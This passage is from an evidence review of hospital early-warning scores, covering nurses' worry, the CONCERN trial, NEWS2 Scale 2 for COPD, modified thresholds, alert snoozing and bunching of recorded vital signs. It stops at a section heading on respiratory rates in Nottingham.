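Nurses often say that it is doctors who defer to the score. One of the London nurses had many times told a doctor that a patient looked unwell and been told that the NEWS was zero. The Danish nurses said that doctors gave their concern less weight when the score was low. One of them, an emergency nurse, explained that doctors also use the scores to decide whom to see first. A patient with a low score may therefore wait even when the doctor takes the nurse's concern seriously.

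The five doctors whom Jones and colleagues interviewed in Perth gave a different account, saying that they found the frequent calls about mild triggers distracting. Their hospital uses a colour-coded chart rather than NEWS2. One doctor called the calls a "box checking exercise" and recalled one about a heart rate of 40 in a young, healthy patient. But another said they would come to the bedside if a nurse was concerned, even when busy. Two more said they depended on nurses' judgement or took concern as a sign that something was wrong.

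Part of the difference may come from what nurses say when they call. Most of the Perth nurses had thought about the patient before calling, but they rarely explained their reasoning to the doctor. One apologised for calling and blamed the chart. A doctor who hears only that a reading has crossed a threshold can't tell whether the nurse is worried, and may mistake a serious call for a routine one. The doctors may also have described their own behaviour too favourably. Four other doctors dropped out before being interviewed, and neither the Danish nor the Australian researchers watched how a doctor responded to a nurse who was worried about a low-scoring patient.

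A high score can also have less effect over time. In *Clinician Emotions Surrounding Pediatric Oncology Patient Deterioration*, which concerns a children's score, a doctor said that a call about a high score made both nurse and doctor more alert. But if the score stayed high, clinicians could develop a false sense of comfort and pay less attention.

### Does an alert tell doctors anything new?

An alert is useful to a doctor only if it changes what the doctor believes about the patient. There is little direct evidence from doctors who receive EDI alerts about whether this happens. Byrd and colleagues found that staff in Minnesota already knew about most deteriorations, but they based this on the notes and did not ask the doctors.

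Asking staff afterwards is not much better. In *Escalation of care in children at high risk of clinical deterioration*, 102 physicians and 120 nurses at a children's hospital rated how likely their patient had been to deteriorate. Higher ratings were associated with greater escalation of care during the same 24 hours. But the staff already knew how much care the child had received, which may have influenced their ratings, and they were rating the patients rather than the alerts.

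A better study would ask clinicians for their own estimate before they see the alert, then compare the estimate and the alert with what happens to the patient. *Assessing Clinical Impressions of Early Warning Score Integration* (Tran, Ramchandani and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a similar study at the Ottawa Hospital in Canada. High-risk ward patients wear a portable monitor, and software combines up to five vital signs into the Visensia Safety Index, which runs from 0 to 5 and is updated every minute. A score of 3 or more alerts the response team.

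Each day a response nurse records how likely the ward staff and the team think the patient is to deteriorate. The researchers plan to compare the accuracy of these judgements with that of the alerts, and to interview doctors and nurses about the system. By April 2025 they had finished enrolling patients and expected to submit their results that summer.

The comparison is flawed because the team reviews any alerts during its daily assessment and can see the index on a screen or a phone, so its estimates will partly reflect the software. If the clinicians and the index agree, the researchers will not be able to tell whether the clinicians had recognised the danger themselves or relied on the index.

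## Does a nurse's worry detect what the score misses?

In a study of 3,522 Dutch surgical patients, nurses' worry predicted deterioration almost as well as an early-warning score, and adding the signs that make nurses worry improved the score's predictions. But most of the events were transfers to intensive care, which a worried nurse can bring about by calling a doctor. The strongest evidence that worry is useful comes from a randomised trial of software that infers it from how nurses keep their records.

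### Worry as a reason to call

According to the review *Rapid response systems*, nurses had long noticed patients who were "going off" but had neither the authority nor the training to act. Medical emergency teams gave them the authority by making worry a reason to call. At the hospital studied in *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery*, a poster on every ward listed the calling criteria, starting with "staff member is worried about the patient". Any clinical employee could call, including physiotherapists and social workers.

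In *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) explain that hospitals differ in how much weight they give to worry. If worry is a criterion on its own, a nurse can call the team to a patient with normal vital signs, but if it only supplements a score, the vital signs must also have started to worsen. Six of the seven Australian emergency teams in their review had worry as a criterion. The three British outreach teams used aggregate scores instead.

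NEWS2 gives no points for worry, but under its guidance, worried staff should escalate whatever the total. In England, staff can also ask a separate team for a review under Martha's Rule, which is better known for letting families do so.

It is unclear how often worry prompts staff to call for help. *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier studies in which it was the most common reason for calling a rapid response team. But in *The Epidemiology of Emergency Calls in a Tertiary Emergency Department*, which covers admitted patients who were still in the emergency department, "serious concern" prompted 41 of 600 calls, while low blood pressure prompted 310. A nurse who is worried about a patient with low blood pressure may well give the blood pressure as the reason.

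### The signs behind the worry

Douw and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and collected 170 descriptions of what worries nurses, which they reduced to 37 signs in 10 groups. One group was a gut feeling that the nurse could not explain. The other nine make up the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS). The examples in the table come from their review.

| Indicator | What the nurse may notice |
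|---|---|
| Breathing | Noisy breathing, sentences cut short, more oxygen needed to hold the same saturation |
| Circulation | Pale, grey, clammy or cold skin |
| Temperature | Shivering fits, fever |
| Mental state | Lethargy, confusion |
| Agitation | Restlessness, anxiety |
| Pain | New or increasing pain |
| Unexpected course | No progress, swollen abdomen, nausea, bleeding |
| The patient's own account | Feeling unwell, a sense of impending doom |
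| The nurse's impression | Changed behaviour, a staring look, "does not look good" |

Some of these signs overlap with NEWS2, which also covers temperature and confusion. But NEWS2 does not measure pain, agitation or a slow recovery.

In seven of the 18 studies, nurses were worried before the vital signs got worse. Most of this research was retrospective, and a nurse whose patient has collapsed is more likely to remember having worried than one whose patient recovered. Douw and colleagues therefore called for a study in which nurses recorded their worry as it arose.

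### Worry and the score in surgical patients

Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues (2016), in *Nurses’ ‘worry’ as predictor of deteriorating surgical ward patients*, studied 3,522 patients on three surgical wards of a 500-bed teaching hospital. Nurses recorded their worry and the nine indicators once per shift and whenever they became worried. Of the patients, 102 (2.9%) had an unplanned transfer to intensive or high-dependency care or died unexpectedly. The study compared how well each measure separated these patients from the rest.

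| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Worry alone | 0.81 |
| Nine indicators | 0.85 |
| Early-warning score | 0.86 |
| Nine indicators, with worry added | 0.87 |
| Nine indicators, with the early-warning score added | 0.91 |

The rise from 0.86 to 0.91 suggests that the indicators contain information that the vital signs do not. But the result comes from a single hospital, and the researchers excluded mentally incapacitated patients and non-native speakers, who may be the least able to tell a nurse that they feel unwell.

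The same team's *Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) looked at patients whose score was still too low to trigger a call. Among those with only slightly abnormal vital signs, nurses had recorded worry and the indicators significantly more often for patients who went on to have an event. Events were more likely in patients with more indicators. This is the most direct evidence that worry can detect what the score misses, although 97 of the 102 events were transfers, which staff decide on.

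### What worried nurses did

The same hospital also recorded what nurses did about their worry. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) covers 46,571 sets of measurements taken over a year, of which 18,727 were normal. Nurses expressed worry at 605 of the normal sets (3%) and called the doctor about 62 of those. More than half of the calls led to an intervention the patient needed.

That success rate is far higher than the one for NEWS2 alarms in Birmingham, but interventions are much more common than deaths or transfers. Nurses presumably called about the patients who worried them most, so the rate would probably have fallen if they had called about all 605. The study could not determine whether calls based on worry took up too much of doctors' time.

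Focus groups with 20 surgical nurses at a Dutch hospital suggest why so few called (Peerboom, Hafsteinsdóttir and colleagues, 2022, *Surgical nurses’ responses to worry*). The nurses said that when they were worried but NEWS2 was normal, they gathered more information, compared it with how the patient had been before, asked a colleague to take a look, and made the patient as comfortable as they could. They felt that doctors did not take their worry seriously, so they looked for something more convincing to report.

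Peerboom and colleagues conclude that this search delays escalation. They did not measure the delay, and nurses presumably spent part of that time on assessments that a doctor would have wanted anyway. Still, permission to call at any score is little help to a nurse who expects the doctor to ask for a number.

### A Belgian scale and its net benefit

The Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale gives nurses' worry a numerical score. Nurses rate nine signs on a three-point scale from "not present" to "very present", and a total of 5 or more counts as a warning. The signs include lethargy, restlessness, changed skin colour, a staring gaze and difficulty speaking. Its designers intended it to work also for patients who cannot easily answer questions.

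*Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024) compared the scale with NEWS in 313 patients at a hospital near Brussels. Ten patients died, needed a resuscitation call or went to intensive care unexpectedly within 24 hours. The intuition scale flagged nine of them, while a NEWS of 5 or more flagged three. The intuition scale also raised more false alarms, 22 compared with 8 for NEWS.

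The researchers used net benefit to weigh the extra detections against the extra false alarms. Net benefit is the number of correct alarms minus a penalty for each false one, divided by the number of patients:

Net benefit = (correct alarms − false alarms × weight) / number of patients

The weight given to a false alarm depends on how many patients staff are willing to review to find one in danger. If they would review ten, they accept nine unnecessary reviews for each useful one, so a false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a correct one. The table applies that weight to the Belgian counts.

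| Rule for calling | Correct alarms | False alarms | Net benefit per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS of 5 or more | 3 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Intuition scale of 5 or more | 9 | 22 | 2.1 |
| Either | 10 | 28 | 2.2 |

Calling for a review because of either the score or a nurse's worry finds one more patient for every six extra false alarms, or seven extra reviews. Haegdorens and colleagues therefore recommend using both only where staff are willing to do more than seven reviews to find one patient. Hospitals that respond to every NEWS2 of 5 already accept many more reviews than that for each patient they find.

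With only ten events, one patient more or less changes the sensitivity by 10 percentage points. The sample was probably not typical either, since about 3.2% of these patients had an event within a day, roughly 15 times the rate in Birmingham. Nurses filled in the form when they could or when a patient worried them, so they may have recorded sicker patients more often. An unexpected event in a patient without a form would not have counted against the scale. The Dutch study is a better guide because it had ten times as many events, and it found that the nurses' signs alone did no better than the score.

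### Does worry cause the transfer?

A nurse's worry, like a score that staff can see, may prompt the transfer it seems to predict. Romero-Brufau and colleagues provide the best data on this. On four wards at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, nurses gave each patient a Worry Factor from 0 to 4 at the start of the shift and updated it if their worry changed. A score of 2 or more meant the nurse thought the patient was deteriorating.

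Nurses' Worry Factor scores predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours with an AUROC of at least 0.92. But nurses contacted a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant in 93% of cases when they raised a score to 2 during a shift, and in 98% at a score of 4. A rapid response call followed 63% of scores of 4 within 24 hours. The study cannot show how many transfers would have happened without the nurse's call.

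The researchers therefore also asked three reviewers, who did not know the score, whether each patient had been deteriorating and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. At least two said yes in 380 of 492 cases (77%). But the reviewers could read the full record, including any notes on what staff did next. They also saw only cases that nurses had flagged, so the 77% does not show how many deteriorating patients the nurses missed.

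The risk of transfer to intensive care was 0.15% per patient-day overall and 2.6% after a worry score of 3 or 4, so most worry was a false alarm if judged by transfers. But nurses were right about three times in four that a patient needed a doctor.

A transfer that follows a call is not necessarily a mistake, because the doctors involved can judge the patient themselves. Deaths and cardiac arrests would be a fairer test, since staff do not decide whether they happen, but the Dutch cohort had only 5 unexpected deaths and the Mayo study only 7 resuscitation calls.

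Accuracy also varied with experience. Reviewers confirmed 68% of the deteriorations reported by first-year nurses and 79% of those reported by more experienced nurses. Both groups worked at a hospital that, in the researchers' words, hires "carefully selected and highly trained" nurses. When a charge nurse independently scored the same patients, the two nurses agreed on whether the patient was deteriorating 93% of the time, but most patients were clearly stable, which made agreement easier.

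### Inferring worry from the record

DENWIS and the Worry Factor both require nurses to fill in another form, whereas CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) uses what they already record. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often and write more. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues built a model that detects this pattern (*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, 2021).

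For vital signs, the model uses how often nurses recorded each one in the past 12 hours, and whether they did so at a usual or an unusual time, rather than the readings themselves. CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* gives the example of a white blood cell count taken at 2 am. The model also counts comments, nursing notes, as-needed medicines given and scheduled medicines withheld, and picks out topics such as pain or "general concern" in the notes.

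Comments on oxygen saturation were a particularly strong signal. Nurses told the researchers that they write these comments to let the doctor know they keep turning up the oxygen to hold the reading steady. One weakness of NEWS2 is how it handles a saturation that stays normal only because the patient is getting more oxygen.

The developers say that CONCERN identifies patients at risk 42 hours earlier than other scores. The figure comes from comparing how strongly each score predicted events at different times ahead. A red (high-risk) CONCERN score predicted events 48 hours ahead about as well as a high NEWS or MEWS predicted events 6 hours ahead. This does not mean that each patient's alarm came 42 hours sooner. The events included rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care, which worried nurses help to bring about.

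*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes the underlying problem in an intensive care model. Staff order a blood test when they suspect that a patient is deteriorating, so a model that uses the order as an input partly records their suspicion. CONCERN's developers deliberately designed their score to capture staff suspicion. The patient's nurse may learn nothing new from the score, but a doctor can learn from it that the nurse is worried.

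Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page reports that the approach also worked in a study of data from 208 American hospitals. The page calls the study independent, but two leaders of the CONCERN project co-wrote it.

### The CONCERN trial

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which took place in four hospitals in two health systems in the north-eastern United States. The researchers randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units either to show the score or to continue as usual. Each health system took part for a year, one from October 2020 and the other from October 2021. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025.

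On the 37 CONCERN units, the software showed nurses and prescribers a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name and updated it every hour. The icon did not interrupt them or require any action, and the hospitals kept their existing escalation policies. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in palliative care or with a do-not-resuscitate order.

| Outcome | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
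|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Cardiac arrests | 123 | 128 | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |

The death rate was 0.55% on CONCERN units and 0.95% on the others. NEJM Journal Watch calculates this as one fewer death per 250 patients. The length-of-stay ratio means stays were 8.6% shorter, although the paper's summary gives 11.2%. The difference in cardiac arrests could be due to chance.

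The trial largely avoids the objection about self-fulfilling predictions, because units were randomly assigned to see the score and staff do not decide whether a patient dies. More transfers and fewer deaths are also consistent with staff moving patients in time to help them. But a 36% lower risk of death is a very large effect for an icon that staff could ignore, and some details of the analysis may have exaggerated it.

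The researchers assigned each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. A patient who moved from a CONCERN ward to a usual-care intensive care unit and died there would count as a usual-care death. Twelve of the 21 intensive care units provided usual care. The analysis adjusted for time in intensive care, which should remove part of this distortion.

It is also unclear which deaths the researchers counted. The text refers to deaths that were the patient's "first negative event", which would leave out anyone who died after a transfer, but a note to the results suggests that they counted all deaths before discharge. If they left out deaths after a transfer, the extra transfers from CONCERN units would have removed some deaths from the count, but not enough to explain the whole difference. At usual-care rates, the CONCERN units would have had about 314 deaths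 and 447 transfers. They had 133 fewer deaths but only 58 more transfers.

Columbia University summarises a later analysis of 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer, in which patients from CONCERN wards died less often than those from usual-care wards. That supports the main result, but the death rate would also be lower if CONCERN wards were transferring patients who were less ill.

The trial did not compare CONCERN with another score shown in the same way, so part of the benefit may come from showing the whole team a coloured flag, whatever score is behind it. The NEWS pop-ups that Bedoya and colleagues studied had no clear effect on deaths or transfers, but they interrupted nurses and did not show doctors that a nurse was worried.

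CONCERN also depends on how nurses chart. On a short-staffed ward where nurses lack time for routine observations, a patient could score low even if the nurses were worried. A nurse who sees a yellow icon may check the patient more often, which could push the score higher. Outsiders cannot easily examine these effects because the team treats the algorithm as intellectual property and will not share it. The trial also took place in the same hospitals whose records the developers had used to build and test the model.

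Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for the website JournalFeed, was enthusiastic but advised hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting CONCERN. In the trial, unplanned transfers rose from 13.5 to 15.3 per 1,000 stays. A hospital with a full intensive care unit could not move those patients sooner, even with an earlier warning.

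## When may clinicians change a patient's thresholds or silence the alert?

NEWS2 allows a competent clinician to set a different threshold for one patient, and hospitals commonly leave that decision to doctors. After such a change, nurses can leave an alert unanswered without breaking the protocol. Software can also hold alerts back, for six hours at Duke and up to a day at Stanford. These measures cut false alarms, but they can hide a real decline, and few studies can show how often that happens.

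### One patient on two oxygen scales

Some people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, usually have an oxygen saturation of about 89%. Some also retain carbon dioxide, a condition called hypercapnic respiratory failure, which doctors confirm with a blood gas test. Too much oxygen can worsen this retention and make these patients dangerously ill, so doctors aim for a saturation of 88–92%.

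NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for them, Scale 2. The table adds the points for saturation to the 2 points for supplemental oxygen.

| Reading | Points on Scale 1 | Points on Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 89% on air | 3 | 0 |
| 89% on oxygen | 5 | 2 |
| 85% on oxygen | 5 | 4 |
| 97% on oxygen | 2 | 5 |

On Scale 1, a patient who needs oxygen to reach his usual saturation of 89% scores 5 points from saturation and oxygen use alone, which is enough for an urgent review. If he falls to 85%, his score stays the same, because 89% already earns the maximum for saturation. The nurse can lower those 5 points to 2 by turning up the oxygen until he reaches 97%, but this could harm him.

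The Royal College of Physicians added Scale 2 after clinicians warned that NEWS could encourage staff to give too much oxygen to patients who may need a target saturation of 88–92%. The College accepts that 5 points might be right when such a patient first arrives, since the score would bring a clinician to the bedside. But if that clinician decided that this target was right, staff had no way to reset the score on the old chart.

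### Who may authorise Scale 2

The Royal College of Physicians allows staff to use Scale 2 only if a blood gas test has confirmed hypercapnic respiratory failure, during this admission or an earlier one. A "competent clinical decision maker", someone who can establish whether the patient has or has had the condition, must make the decision and record it in the notes. Staff then cross out the unused scale on the chart. In its 2020 guidance, the College acknowledged that hospitals often used Scale 2 for COPD patients with no evidence of hypercapnia, and that staff commonly did not document the decision.

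Under the Sherwood Forest policy by Simpson and Simpson, only a registrar or a more senior doctor may make the decision. An outreach nurse may change the setting in the electronic record once the doctor's decision is in the notes. The policy is looser than the College's rule in that it also covers patients who are only at risk of hypercapnic respiratory failure.

Staff can easily use the wrong scale. The College suggests aiming for 88–92% in anyone who may have the condition until the blood gas result arrives, but it treats the target and the scale as separate decisions. A patient can therefore be within the target range and still score 3 for saturation. An observation chart from the General Medical Council (2023) blurs the distinction with the instruction "Use Scale 2 if target range is 88–92%", although it adds that a qualified clinician must direct this.

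*NEWS 2 – too little evidence to implement?*, by Hodgson and colleagues, cites a 2014 national audit in which 78% of patients admitted with worsening COPD had a blood gas test, and 44% of those tested were hypercapnic. If staff put every COPD patient on Scale 2, more than half of those tested would be on the wrong scale, and the right scale for the untested 22% would be unknown.

Using Scale 2 by mistake can make a patient's score too low or too high. A patient with pneumonia and previously healthy lungs whose saturation drops to 89% on air would score 0 for saturation instead of 3, and might get no urgent review. Once oxygen had raised his saturation to 97%, he would score 5 instead of 2, and the nurse would have to call for a review even though he was improving.

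### Does Scale 2 improve prediction?

The largest comparison found that Scale 2 for oxygen saturation does not predict death better than the original scale. In *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2019) recalculated scores for 251,266 admissions to five hospitals in Oxford and Portsmouth and checked which readings came within 24 hours before a death. Among the 1,394 admissions with hypercapnic respiratory failure recorded on an oxygen prescription, the AUROC for death within 24 hours was 0.862 with the original scale and 0.841 with Scale 2.

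At a threshold of 5 in this group, Scale 2 reduced false alarms from 42.2% to 31.2% of readings not followed by a death. But the share of readings in the last 24 hours of life that raised no alarm rose from 9.3% to 19.1%. Only 3.0% of Scale 2 alarms preceded a death, compared with 2.5% on the original scale.

To simulate misuse, the researchers also applied Scale 2 to patients who were not at risk of hypercapnia. At a threshold of 5, false alarms roughly doubled, from 6.4% to 12.6% of readings not followed by death within 24 hours, while sensitivity rose by only 1.5 percentage points. One of the researchers, Gary Smith, had helped design the original NEWS.

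Critics questioned whether Pimentel and colleagues had identified the right patients, because the study relied on prescriptions and diagnosis codes. Tirkkonen, Karlsson and Skrifvars (2019), in *National early warning score (NEWS) and the new alternative SpO2 scale*, instead used blood gas results at a Finnish university hospital. Of 886 patients whom the rapid response team had seen, 104 had confirmed hypercapnia. When these 104 were rescored on Scale 2, the AUROC for predicting immediate transfer to intensive care or a new limit on treatment stayed at 0.73 for the whole group. These patients were already ill enough for someone to call the team, and 104 is too few to detect a small difference.

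A third study favoured Scale 2. Echevarria, Steer and Bourke (2019), in *Comparison of early warning scores in patients with COPD exacerbation*, scored 2,645 patients on arrival at six British hospitals. Using Scale 2 for every patient gave an AUROC of 0.72 for death in hospital, compared with 0.65 for NEWS and 0.70 for NEWS2 used as the College intends. The difference between 0.72 and 0.70 could be due to chance. Echevarria and colleagues concluded that using Scale 2 for all these patients safely reduced alerts. They tested a single admission score against death at any time during the stay, so their results are weaker evidence of whether the scale would detect a decline on the ward.

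Following this finding, AHSN NENC's *Some DECAF and a few PEARLs* (2021), a newsletter from an NHS network in north-east England and north Cumbria, recommends Scale 2 for all COPD patients, including those with normal carbon dioxide. This contradicts the College's guidance. The newsletter's argument is that about 4% of these patients die in hospital, yet 72% score 5 or more.

Hodgson and colleagues saw the opposite danger, that Scale 2 could understate a patient's risk. Among their COPD patients, 62 had scored 7 or more on NEWS and died, and Scale 2 would have put 27 of them in a lower risk band. Bryan Williams, the College's clinical adviser on NEWS2, replied that they had misapplied the scale to patients without confirmed hypercapnia and that the answer was more education. Smith, Redfern and colleagues (2019), in *The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2)*, took this as an admission that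 the scale puts patients at risk wherever staff lack the training.

All these researchers calculated Scale 2 from existing readings, so none could test whether it stops staff giving too much oxygen, which is its main purpose. It might protect patients from excess oxygen even if it predicts death slightly worse. To find out, researchers would have to compare how much oxygen patients received on wards with and without Scale 2.

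An alternative is to include the patient's recent scores in the calculation. Forster, McKeever and colleagues, in *Predicting Outcome in Acute Respiratory Admissions*, added the highest NEWS2 of the previous 24 hours to the latest one and set the threshold for the sum at 12. A patient with a steady score of 5 has a sum of 10, which triggers no call. Among COPD patients in Nottingham, this method reduced the number of scores reaching the threshold by 11.2% without missing more deaths, and clinicians did not have to change anything for individual patients. It has not yet been tried on a ward.

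### Modified calling criteria in Australia and New Zealand

Many Australian hospitals call a medical emergency team when any one reading passes a limit. If a patient's usual reading is past the limit, a doctor can change it for that patient. Monash Health Library's 2024 literature search, *Modifications to MET Call Criteria*, includes a comparison by Considine and colleagues of policies at five health services in Victoria. All five required that medical staff make any change, but their other recommendations varied. In Adelaide, clinicians record the new limit on the observation chart.

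The library also summarises six studies of how these patients fare, led by Ganju, Kerkham, Crouch, Sprogis, Chinthamuneedi and Baylis.

| Study | Patients studied | Share with modified criteria | Outcomes for those with modified criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganju (2019) | 620 patients seen by a response team | 63.4% | More repeat calls and more deaths |
| Kerkham (2020) | Patients seen by a response team in Launceston, Tasmania | – | Longer stays, more deaths and no fewer repeat calls |
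| Crouch (2021) | 45,912 admissions | 1.7% | Cardiac arrest in 0.9%, against 0.2% of all admissions, and more deaths |
| Sprogis (2021) | 430 inpatients on one day | 6.0% | No deaths, cardiac arrests or transfers to intensive care |
| Chinthamuneedi (2023) | 4,009 admissions in Toowoomba, Queensland | 6.8% | No difference in team calls |
| Baylis (2024) | 14,159 emergency department admissions | 5.1% | More team calls, unplanned intensive care and deaths within 72 hours |

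Ganju's share is so much higher because every patient in that study had already needed a team.

Most of these results look alarming partly because doctors modify criteria for patients who are already in more danger. *Modifications to medical emergency team activation criteria and implications for patient safety* (Sprogis, Street and colleagues, 2021) lists three reasons for a change: a chronic abnormality, a limit on treatment, or recent treatment for deterioration. Any of these makes death or another call more likely, whatever the threshold. In the study, 47.8% of patients with modified criteria had met the standard criteria for an emergency call in the previous 24 hours, a far higher share than among other patients.

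Baylis and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups and still found a higher risk. But they could adjust only for what was in the record, which may not have included the doctor's reason for the change. In Ganju's study, deaths were associated with limits "more conservative" than the standard ones. If that means limits that trigger a call sooner, doctors probably set them because they were worried, and the change is very unlikely to have caused the deaths.

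The reassuring study, by Sprogis and colleagues, is no more conclusive, because it included only 26 patients with modified criteria. None of them died, but the true death rate could still be as high as about 11%. All 30 changes the study found meant that a call would be triggered only at a more extreme reading. Eight of them raised the upper limit for breathing rate, and the College calls fast breathing a powerful sign of acute illness.

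The Toowoomba study comes closest to showing whether a modified limit hides a patient's decline. Adverse events affected 93.3% of the patients who went beyond their modified limits and 3.8% of those who stayed within them. Chinthamuneedi and colleagues concluded that modification harms patients. However, hidden decline would appear among the patients who stayed within their modified limits, and few of them had adverse events. A more direct test would count the patients who came to harm after a reading that was outside the standard limit but within the modified one.

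Hospitals can also alter a score for everyone. Pirret and colleagues (2022) studied a New Zealand hospital's modified version of the national early-warning score and found that removing the modifications would have significantly reduced triggers for the emergency team, particularly among Māori patients. A local change that looks neutral can therefore affect one group of patients more than another.

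### Plans that limit the response

A doctor may also decide in advance how far treatment should go. At Sherwood Forest, a registrar or more senior doctor records this as a ceiling of treatment. Under a ceiling of "ward-based care", for example, a patient who gets worse may have fluids, antibiotics and oxygen through a mask, but will not go to intensive care. Someone should still see the patient when the score is high. If ward treatment is failing, they may need to relieve breathlessness or pain and talk to the family.

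A decision not to attempt resuscitation is narrower, since it applies only if the patient's heart stops. Without a separate ceiling on treatment, the patient may still be a candidate for intensive care, and a score of 7 requires the same response as in anyone else. Staff who read the decision as a limit on all treatment could leave a curable infection untreated.

For patients in the last days of life, the Sherwood Forest software has a setting that turns off scheduled observations and automatic alerts. The Royal College of Physicians wants staff to record the decision to stop scoring in the patient's notes. Nurses may still take a single reading for the patient's comfort, such as a temperature before giving medicine for a fever.

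Often nobody has made a plan for limiting treatment before the alert. In the Finnish study, which excluded patients with existing limits on treatment, the response team set new limits for 66 of the 886 patients it saw (7.4%). Kerkham and colleagues suggest discussing the goals of care when a patient has several modified triggers. Repeatedly loosening the thresholds may mean that doctors no longer expect the patient to improve but have not yet said so.

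### Snoozed, skipped and dismissed alerts

The software at Duke recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes, so a patient who stayed above the threshold all day could trigger 72 pages to the response nurse. After one page, the software snoozes notifications about that patient for six hours, which limits them to about four a day. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation worked with the response nurses to lengthen the snooze from four hours to six and to exclude patients receiving comfort care.

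The snooze covers every notification, so if a patient's risk rises further an hour after the first page, the system does not send another. The ward nurse has to notice the change and call. At Duke's Raleigh hospital, the nurse who assesses a flagged patient also adds them to a list for follow-up over the next 24 hours, so someone keeps checking on the patient during the snooze.

At Stanford, the phone message goes out only the first time the model flags a patient in any 24-hour period. When the pop-up returns a day later and prompts another huddle, the patient's nurses will usually not have been at the first one. The workflow therefore requires the team to tell the next shift about the plan.

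At Sherwood Forest, a registered nurse can also silence an alert for a responder, such as the outreach team, by removing them from the electronic system's notification list. Staff call this "de-toggling", and the policy permits it only if the notes contain a management plan. Support workers cannot do it. If the plan allows less frequent observations, the nurse skips a set and selects "Agreed plan documented in notes" as the reason, so an auditor can check whether the plan exists.

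### Keeping a change from outlasting its reason

A modified threshold is most dangerous when it stays in place after the patient's condition changes. At Sherwood Forest, a doctor must consult a specialty registrar or someone more senior before changing a threshold, write down the reason and a review date, and tell the patient's nurse in person. Staff mention the change at handovers and ward meetings.

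In the policy's example, doctors accept a systolic pressure of 91 to 98 for a patient. Within that range the pressure scores 0 instead of the usual 2. At 90 the standard score of 3 applies, and the nurse must escalate. The score gives no warning as the pressure falls from 98 to 91, but the range is narrow, so only a small decline can go unnoticed.

For patients with chronic respiratory failure who always score for low oxygen, the Royal College of Physicians wants a competent clinician to reassess the individual threshold every day. Daily review and review dates both depend on someone remembering, and if nobody does, the altered threshold stays in force. The alert snoozes at Duke and Stanford expire automatically. A hospital could make modified thresholds expire too, returning to the standard limits at a set time unless a doctor renews the change. If the doctor renewed the change late, the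 nurse would get some false alarms.

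## Are vital signs recorded so as to stay below the trigger?

A nurse can avoid triggering a call by recording a reading just inside the threshold, and nobody who checks the chart later can tell, whereas a doctor who changes a patient's threshold has to write the decision down. At a hospital in Adelaide, recorded pulses, oxygen saturations and systolic pressures cluster just inside the chart's limits. Respiratory rates in Nottingham cluster even more at 20, the highest value that scores zero on NEWS2, but the ways nurses count and estimate breathing could explain that. It is impossible to tell from the recorded numbers whether anyone meant to avoid a call.

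### Looking for bunching in Adelaide

Bunching is an excess of recorded values on the side of a threshold that avoids a consequence. Economists use the term when unusually many taxpayers report incomes just below the start of a higher tax bracket. To detect bunching, researchers fit a smooth curve to all the values to estimate how often each would occur if the threshold had no influence. They then look for an excess above the curve on the side that avoids the consequence.

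Digit preference, the habit of recording even or round numbers, complicates the search. Many thresholds are round numbers, so a spike at a systolic pressure of 100 might come from rounding alone. Kleinig, To and colleagues (2024), in *Vital sign measurements demonstrate terminal digit bias and boundary effects*, estimated both effects together. They used 2,724,782 readings from 15,734 stays on general and acute medical wards. In outline, their model was:

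Count at a value = smooth curve + extra if even + extra if a multiple of 5 + extra if a multiple of 10 + extra at a chart limit

The last term measures bunching. The researchers ran the analysis for oxygen saturation separately, because it has so few possible values.

| Measurement | Readings | Extra even numbers | Extra multiples of 5 | Bunching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 749,941 | 26.1% | 22.8% | At 60 and 99 |
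| Respiratory rate | 644,600 | 93.5% | None | None |
| Oxygen saturation | 757,726 | None | None | At 95% |
| Systolic pressure | 572,515 | 18.8% | 34.9% | At 100 |

The spike in pulse readings at 99 is the most convincing result, because rounding would turn 99 into 100. Systolic pressures of 100 were also more common than expected, even after the model allowed for round numbers. Digit preference explained the spikes at 170 and 180, which a researcher looking only at the histogram could have mistaken for bunching.

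The article reports that the excesses were statistically significant but not how large they were, so the number of missed responses can't be calculated. Any missed responses would also have been fairly minor. A blood pressure below 100 or an oxygen saturation below 95% required staff to check vital signs more often, while the limits for calling a doctor or the emergency team were more extreme.

A stronger test would compare hospitals whose charts have different limits. Under NEWS2, the last values that score zero are a pulse of 90, a saturation of 96% and a systolic pressure of 111. If staff are responding to the chart, the excess should move to those values when a hospital adopts NEWS2. Kleinig and colleagues studied one hospital with one chart, so they could not check this.

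### Twenty breaths a minute in Nottingham

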